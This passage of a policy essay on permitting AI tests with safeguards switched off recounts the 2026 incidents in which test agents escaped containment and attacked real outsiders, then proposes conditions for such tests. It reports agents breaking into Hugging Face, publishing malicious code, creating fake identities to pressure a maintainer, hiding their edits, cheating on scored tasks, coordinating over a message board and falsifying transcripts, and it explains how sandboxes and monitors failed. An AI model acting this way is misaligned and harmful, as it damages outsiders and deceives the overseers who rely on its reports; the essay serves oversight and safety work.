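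In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily know what officials test or which results would delay a release. The framework also does little about tests that a developer runs months before release, and a model kept for internal use has no release date from which to count back 30 days.

### Whether the line belongs at release

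In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that safety checks just before release come too late for some risks. It accepted that such checks work for many products. A car that fails a crash test does not endanger the people who would have bought it.

An unreleased AI model can endanger the public in ways that an unsold car cannot. Thieves could steal its weights, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also act on goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. METR noted that a company can end the risk of internal misuse by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

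METR still wanted companies to test models before release, but it also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights before building stronger models, and disclose how they manage these risks. When METR wrote this, the danger from an agent's unintended goals was largely a prediction. In the incidents of July 2026, agents harmed outsiders during tests, which is good evidence for that prediction.

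Supporters of the exclusion make two main arguments. The first is that it protects freedom of research. Scientists try many ideas that never become products, and they would try fewer if each one needed a product's documentation. The second is that a developer cannot meet some of the requirements, such as writing instructions for use or measuring how accurately a system does its job, until it has decided what that job is.

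Both arguments are good reasons to delay the paperwork for a finished product, but much weaker reasons to delay basic security. A developer can secure a model's weights, monitor its agents and report an escape without knowing what product the model will become. Similarly, German law lets the product rules for the stamping line wait but requires protection for the fitters from the start. Laws on negligence and computer crime protect outsiders from an AI test, but mostly by penalising harm after it has happened.

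Critics also fear that companies will label products as research, much as Lyman accused the Department of Energy of labelling commercial reactors as tests. A developer could call a model experimental for a year while using it every day to build products for sale. Apollo's narrow reading would prevent this, because research would no longer be the model's only purpose. But a narrow exclusion also brings more university scientists under the Act, and Wernick and Meding warn that the Act's paperwork could hinder science.

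Regular reports would depend less on these labels. Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports for unreleased models, partly because a deadline tied to release encourages developers to rush their assessments. They add that the law should set a minimum standard for the assessments, since a developer that only has to report what it finds has a reason not to look hard. California's quarterly summaries have this weakness, because developers have to summarise only the assessments they have made.

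## What happened when AI models were tested without their safeguards

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents. On 4 August AISI reported one. Meta made a similar disclosure early that month, according to Digital Health Insights, about a model that breached another company while Meta was testing it.

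OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published detailed accounts of their tests, all of which ran without the developers' cyber classifiers so that the results would show the models' full ability. The remaining protections differed. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, a partner had left Anthropic's agents online by mistake, and OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them offline.

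### Internet access that AISI had allowed

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, during a routine comparison of a new simulated network with an older one. The agents had to find protected data on the network. AISI let them use the open internet, partly so they could download tools.

Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. People on the internet had much less protection. Their main safeguard in practice was alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet or deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with this training needed such instructions.

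AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test. Nearly all of them came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

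GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. OpenAI said they amounted to going online in ways the test's main instructions prohibited, according to *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider. The instructions may have ruled out some uses of the internet without mentioning others.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then, agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

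AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its earlier judgement about internet access as models improved. The arrangement was standard, which is probably why nobody reviewed it. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) from past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

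### A connection left open by mistake

Anthropic has now reported four incidents covering seven runs, all in tests built by one outside partner. According to their instructions, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic adds that the instructions did not specify which systems the agents could attack.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did | Why it stopped |
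|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and in one run downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | 1 | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | It recognised the name of a real company |
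| An early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |

Anthropic believes the 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The site that hosted the package removed it within an hour. The other incidents are harder to dismiss because agents read or changed real people's data.

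Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought an agent might have reached the internet. That search found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

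Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Insider reports that OpenAI's agents also went online by accident, because a testing contractor called Irregular made a configuration error similar to the one made by Anthropic's partner.

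### A barrier that failed at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. Each was meant to work alone in a sandbox, with access to an internal service that supplied approved software. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had disabled not only the classifiers but also the monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox. The argument for removing classifiers does not obviously apply to this monitoring, which need not distort the test results.

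OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
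| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity made the internal software service unavailable | OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own tests |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and made the connection the next day |

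The restart on 7 July should have been a hold point. OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand that agents had been cooperating. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one computing cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

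An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model and had deactivated it.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

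The ExploitGym exercise asks agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Many agents had already worked out their flags by cheating. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions, but agrees that worries about the scorer led many of them to continue.

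The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This matters beyond OpenAI because all these investigations depend heavily on transcripts.

The review was independent but narrow. OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The company could also remove confidential information, although Wijk and colleagues say they disclose any removal of information important to their conclusions.

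### What would have stopped the agents

AISI's sandbox worked as designed, so a stronger one would not have prevented the incident. To prevent it, someone had to decide to close the internet connection. Anthropic had intended to keep its agents offline, and a check before each run could have revealed that they were online. OpenAI had chosen isolation and built a barrier, but it needed more barriers behind that one and staff who would stop the test at the first sign of failure.

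The earlier formula for shutdown functions helps to explain why one barrier may not be enough. An agent that tries to act against outsiders places a demand on the barrier. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. If agents made the same share of attempts in 1,000 runs, and the barrier failed once in every 200 attempts, about one agent would get through:

1,000 × 0.21 × 0.005 ≈ 1

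OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The true rate of attempts might be much lower behind a closed connection, which is harder to misuse than an open one. But the formula assumes that failures are independent, and OpenAI's agents shared their findings with one another.

Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers over the transcripts of its first three incidents. They triggered near the start of each one, probably because the instructions themselves asked for a cyberattack. Leaving the classifiers on would therefore have prevented the tests as well as the attacks, which supports the argument for switching them off during such tests.

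The case for removing some safeguards during testing doesn't support switching off everything else. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have classified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both tests were done with hindsight, so they probably overstate how well these safeguards would have worked in July.

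Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, leaving only instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### The case for blaming the test conditions

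The tests themselves may have produced the behaviour in these incidents. Evaluators gave persistent agents offensive tasks, removed the filters and sometimes left the agents no legitimate way to finish.

OpenAI's figures support this. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the exercise but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules.

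Two of Anthropic's agents also lost their targets. The internal research model started looking elsewhere after the test automatically shut its target down. Anthropic later replayed that part of the run with an instruction allowing the agent to end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the agent gave up within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 agent accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the task eight times, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so.

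False or missing information made matters worse. Telling an agent it has no internet access gives it a reason to think any website it reaches must be fake. Anthropic also tested reminding Mythos 5 which systems were within its task. The agent stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

The test conditions explain why these incidents clustered in cyber tests and why so many involved agents with impossible tasks, but not why models differed. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs in AISI's test and nine of the ten problem runs. If the choice of model made no difference, it would be expected to account for only three or four of the ten. AISI also found that some agents went outside the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

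### The case for blaming the models

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of a simulation. In September it revised this account. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said about their own beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

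The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed it each result from the incident separately, the model judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident it had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused copies of the run at different points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect the real world. Soon after the agent decided to publish its malicious package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none, although it had seen more evidence that the internet was real.

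Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. A notice from the test's operator that access was prohibited stopped it completely. Anthropic's explanation is that some agents misread the evidence that their targets were real, while others did not check whether they were allowed to proceed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own experiments on Mythos 5. The researchers took the agent's working notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the agent continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers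 added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let Mythos 5 continue.

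Anthropic's results were a little more encouraging. When Anthropic inserted a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Perhaps a new, direct warning works better than the same information in old notes, which would fit the result on reminders. The results may also differ because the two groups replayed different incidents.

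Anthropic's replay of AISI's incident suggests that whether the attack began depended heavily on the model. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Both groups then built new simulated tests, to find out how often models would behave this way from the start.

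| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

Mythos 5 is the worst model in both columns, but its successors' results differ sharply between the two. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of behaviour, such as faking an identity. It also used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct, and left the agent no solution within the rules. The 31% and 33% are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often they would do harm elsewhere.

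In every harmful run of Anthropic's replica, the model had correctly concluded that at least some of what it faced was fake. Attacking a fake website harms nobody, so the results are weaker evidence about real targets, though Mythos 5 wrongly drew the same conclusion in July. GPT-6 Astra's result has a similar weakness, because the model stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

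Both companies suspect that training is part of the cause. A model can learn to cheat if its training rewards high scores regardless of how it gets them. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems became more common during one of the training runs behind its internal research model. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. That version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked in any run. However, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

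### Weighing the two explanations

The evidence supports both readings. The test conditions help explain when agents went outside their tasks, and the differences between models help explain which agents did. Mythos 5 would probably have harmed nobody if it had been given a solvable task and no connection. A more cautious model with the same open connection might also have harmed nobody, and most models in AISI's test harmed nobody.

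The test conditions matter more than the model's behaviour to someone deciding whether to allow a test, because the evaluator controls the conditions. Nobody knows in advance how a new model will behave, which is one reason to test it. UK AISI's original arrangement depended on models behaving well, although it was uncertain how they would behave under those conditions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) now says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

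The models' behaviour still matters. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's agents got past controls that the company had strengthened only days earlier, which supports this warning. Developers and evaluators have since adopted stricter rules for these tests.

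### How much the incidents reveal about ordinary use

Most users have different models and settings from those used in the tests. Their products have classifiers on, and few of them ask an agent to attack a computer network for 10 hours or more. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

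Testing and use are not entirely separate, though. iTnews notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without those classifiers to invited organisations for defensive security work. These customers use the model under at least one of the conditions AISI describes as unrepresentative of public use.

The behaviour also appears outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models simulated programming and data tasks that they could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Ordinary users sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, but nobody has measured how often, so a rate of harm can't be calculated from these percentages.

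The incident counts don't give that rate either. Ten of AISI's 122 runs went wrong (about 8%), while Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in about 141,000 (roughly 0.004%). This roughly 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure the tests' relative safety, because many of Anthropic's agents may never have found a connection and the search missed at least one incident.

Newer models may also behave better in tests than they do elsewhere. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs. Later Claude models considered this much more often, and they attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from the models recognising the test.

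## Setting conditions for an AI test with reduced safeguards

After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them after asking every outside tester to commit to a set of practices. AISI changed its approach to internet access, monitoring and task design. OpenAI also tightened its rules for training and testing its most capable models. It told reporters this was not a direct response to the Hugging Face break-in (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*). Together, these rules cover most of the decisions a tester has to make.

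### Deciding what to switch off

The applicant should name the safeguard it wants to switch off and explain what the test would miss if it stayed on. For example, "The cyber classifier blocks attack code, so a low score would not show whether the model can write it" justifies switching off only that classifier. "We need to see the model's full ability" is too vague, because it could justify switching off every safeguard.

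The applicant should then look for a less exposed test that would answer the same question. For a cyber test, the options run roughly from least to most exposed:

- Keep the classifier on and read the model's written reasoning.
- Switch the classifier off and set exercises on a single machine with no network.
- Use a simulated network with no internet access.
- Allow access to a few named websites.
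- Allow access to the whole internet.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model's written reasoning can help testers tell a refusal from a lack of ability. The classifier will often stop a cyber test too early for this to help, but reading the reasoning takes little effort.

AISI used to allow internet access by default in its simulated networks, although it already had finer controls in all its other tests. It now requires staff to justify access each time. A good justification would name the sites the agent needs and explain why saved copies would not be enough. Saying that a real attacker would have internet access is not enough to justify it for a particular test, because that is true of every cyber test.

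### Naming who approves and who can stop the test

The person who approves the test should not belong to the team that needs the results. Anyone watching the test should be able to stop it, but only the approver should be able to restart it.

The permit should also list alarms that stop the test without discussion, such as any unexpected traffic leaving the sandbox. People who see many false alarms can come to expect them. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm in June. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so those exercises stayed in use too long.

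Large tests need hold points as well. Сизов reports that after the July break-in, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run paused while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying staff can't proceed until their training runs meet the new requirements, however long that takes. A hold point without a deadline puts less pressure on reviewers to approve unfinished work.

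### Isolating the agent and checking the isolation

The model usually runs on the developer's servers, while the agent's commands run in a sandbox. Anthropic's default sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. The keys that authorise use of the model stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can't take them.

Anthropic wants testers to verify the sandbox setup before every evaluation. Errors seem fairly common. When Anthropic searched its recent tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems. The configuration file may not match what is running, so reading it is not enough. A tester can run a small program inside the sandbox that tries to reach several outside addresses, while a colleague outside the sandbox watches for traffic.

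Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely and keep the internet disconnected, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The outer sandbox matters because the escape attempt is itself a test with reduced safeguards, run inside a barrier that nobody has fully checked.

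This check relies partly on the model's report of its own success. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July, so supervisors should compare the report with network records that the model can't edit.

The isolation should also hold if one part of it fails. In July OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the service that supplied approved software, according to Xakep's *После взлома Hugging Face в OpenAI приостановили обучение некоторых моделей* (2026). OpenAI has since redesigned its network so that an agent should not gain unauthorised internet access just by taking over one program or supporting service.

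### Giving the agent a task it can finish

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved in principle. AISI is adding a check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. This is a better standard because a task might be solvable only by breaking its rules.

The most convincing way to check that the task can be done is to have a person or a simple script complete it with the same tools and permissions as the agent. The target also has to keep working, since two of the agents in Anthropic's incidents looked elsewhere after losing theirs. A program can monitor the target throughout the run and stop the run if the target fails.

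Some tests can't meet this condition. For example, when a test measures whether an agent can find unknown flaws in a piece of software, nobody knows in advance whether there are any. The agent then needs a command for giving up that works and does not lower its score.

Each set of instructions should name the permitted targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the isolation fails and makes the claim false.

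Written limits alone are a weak safeguard, because Mythos 5 sometimes ignored them in AISI's later experiments. Recent reminders worked better than older ones, so it makes sense to repeat the limits during a long run.

### Monitoring the runs

Anthropic asks testers to give the monitor the agent's permitted scope so that it can detect violations, and to have it follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, so testers could also run a copy of the monitor that sees only the actions and results.

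In its own tests, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs. OpenAI's rule is slower, and accounts of it differ. Xakep reports that OpenAI suspends the activity unless staff can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes of a critical alert, whereas Сизов describes 30 minutes as the target for sending the alert. Either way, half an hour is a long time in a cyber test, since in one of Anthropic's incidents outside systems installed a malicious package within an hour.

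Blocking first causes more unnecessary stops, but testers can usually tolerate them. If a monitor wrongly ended 2% of 1,000 runs, testers would have to repeat 20.

Monitoring also takes computing power, about 20% extra at OpenAI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

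Ending a run does not undo what the agent has done. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site where developers share code, to remove what its agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. The permit should therefore name who will contact outsiders, and that person should have the outsiders' contact details before the run starts.

### Ending the permission

The permit should end on a set date or after a set number of runs, whichever comes first. Charnock and colleagues describe temporary accounts for auditors in other industries that deactivate automatically. A similar account could give access to the unfiltered model and expire with the permit.

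Each new model should need its own approval, because AISI's mistake was to rely on a judgement about earlier models. A new version of the same model should also need approval if further training could have changed its behaviour.

Missing filters can go uncorrected for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractor chats ran without Anthropic's biological-weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026. A register of exemptions with end dates would help prevent this only if somebody knows that the filter is off, so a company should also search its systems for unregistered use without filters. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

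When the test ends, someone should switch the classifier back on, send it a few prohibited requests and confirm that it blocks them. They should also close any accounts the agents created, so that later agents can't reuse them, as happened at AISI.

### How many clean runs are enough

Testers may be tempted to relax the conditions after a series of runs without an incident. Suppose the probability of an incident in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent. The probability of 300 clean runs is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* were above about 1%, that probability would be below 5%:

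(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This is a weak assurance for a large test, because a rate of 1% would mean about ten incidents in the next 1,000 runs. Even a rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Clean runs so far | Highest rate they leave plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of an incident in the next 1,000 runs at that rate |
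|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

Five models caused no incidents in AISI's test, over a total of 44 runs. That is an average of about nine runs per model, and nine runs without an incident can't rule out an incident rate as high as 28% for any one model.

The evidence may be even weaker, because runs are often not independent. If testers run the same 10 tasks 30 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the task, they have 10 independent observations rather than 300, and the highest plausible rate rises to about 26%. A pilot made up of easy tasks also provides little evidence about how the agent behaves on impossible ones.

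Agents can influence one another through shared accounts or messages. An average misbehavior rate of 0.1% could mean that one agent in every 1,000 misbehaves on its own, or that 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 are clean and 100 agents misbehave together in the other one. In the second case, a batch is much less likely to have an incident, but the incident would be far larger, and a few clean batches would do little to rule this pattern out.

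The counts here are of agents that go outside their limits. Good isolation should stop most of these attempts from reaching anyone, so a tester should expect at least one attempt and ask whether the barriers would hold.

### The cost to realism

An isolated agent can't look up a software manual, download an unusual tool or trick a real employee into revealing a password. It may therefore fail a task it could complete outside the test environment, so testers should report its score as a lower bound.

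Testers working without internet access can recover some realism by saving copies of websites, providing a library of tools and simulating the people an attacker might deceive. AISI is building network controls intended to keep its tests realistic while restricting what agents can reach. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside the test's scope.

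Realistic offline tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cyber test using serious, unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he says that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten could cost up to $1 million. One AI developer told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would cost the developer less but move the risk to the owners of the software.

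Safety checks also take time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with one Claude model. If checking the sandbox takes two of five days, a tester will be tempted to skip it. Developers should provide access early enough for the checks, or let testers prepare with an older model and repeat only the final checks on the new one.

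If a monitor ends a run early, the tester should record the result as unresolved. Counting it as a failure would understate the model's capabilities, and the error would be largest for the models most inclined to break out.

### Which industrial conditions carry over

Much of the industrial procedure works for AI tests, including a stated purpose, a named leader, hold points, a register and an end date, which help for the same reasons as in a factory. Before the test starts, AI testers should confirm that they can end every run and cut the network connection, just as fitters test the emergency stop before they first run a stamping press.

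The calculation for a shutdown function applies less well to an AI test. It assumes that demands don't depend on the barrier. That assumption fits rising pressure in a vessel, but an AI agent that fails to get through one barrier can try another, and may pass on what it learns. A barrier that held 199 times out of 200 in the past could fail every time after one agent finds a flaw in it.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test. A good result at a hold point is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for a machine such as a press, which behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

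Harm from a machine is usually local, although Chernobyl was an exception. A fence and signs keep most people away from a press, and the fitters inside know that it is running. An agent with an internet connection can affect people anywhere, and nobody can warn them all or ask for their consent. Network isolation therefore has to replace both the fence and the warnings.

Stopping an AI test usually means losing only time and money, whereas stopping a chemical plant can be dangerous in itself. An AI tester who is unsure whether to stop therefore has much less reason to continue than a plant operator does.

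### Who should grant the exemption

The developer of an unreleased model usually sets the test conditions, because nobody else can supply the model without its filters. For this reason, Anthropic's practices work much like permit conditions. The developer also knows the model best and can decide quickly.

The developer wants the results, often before a release. Outside testers also depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. A tester who refuses to start until the developer fixes a fault might worry about not being invited back.

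Giving the decision to a public body would not be enough on its own. AISI, which is part of the British government, approved the internet access that its own AI agents misused. Separating the people who approve a test from those who run it probably matters more than who employs them.

Separate approvers could include embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

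OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there and publish two reports, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

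Critics doubt that these assessors are independent enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which employees they meet. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

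A right to see every permit and halt any test would give embedded evaluators real influence without the conflict of interest that approving permits would create. They would know enough to judge permits and are close enough to do it quickly, but their main job is to examine the developer's safety work and report on it. Approving tests would make them partly responsible for decisions they might later have to criticise.

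In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, without waiting for release. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

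The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would let the government license independent assessors and suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The proposal mostly concerns models, not individual tests. A law like this should also set minimum conditions for tests, because compulsory testing could mean more tests run without filters, by more organisations.

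David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (post quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In September he had also disputed METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff (quoted in Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

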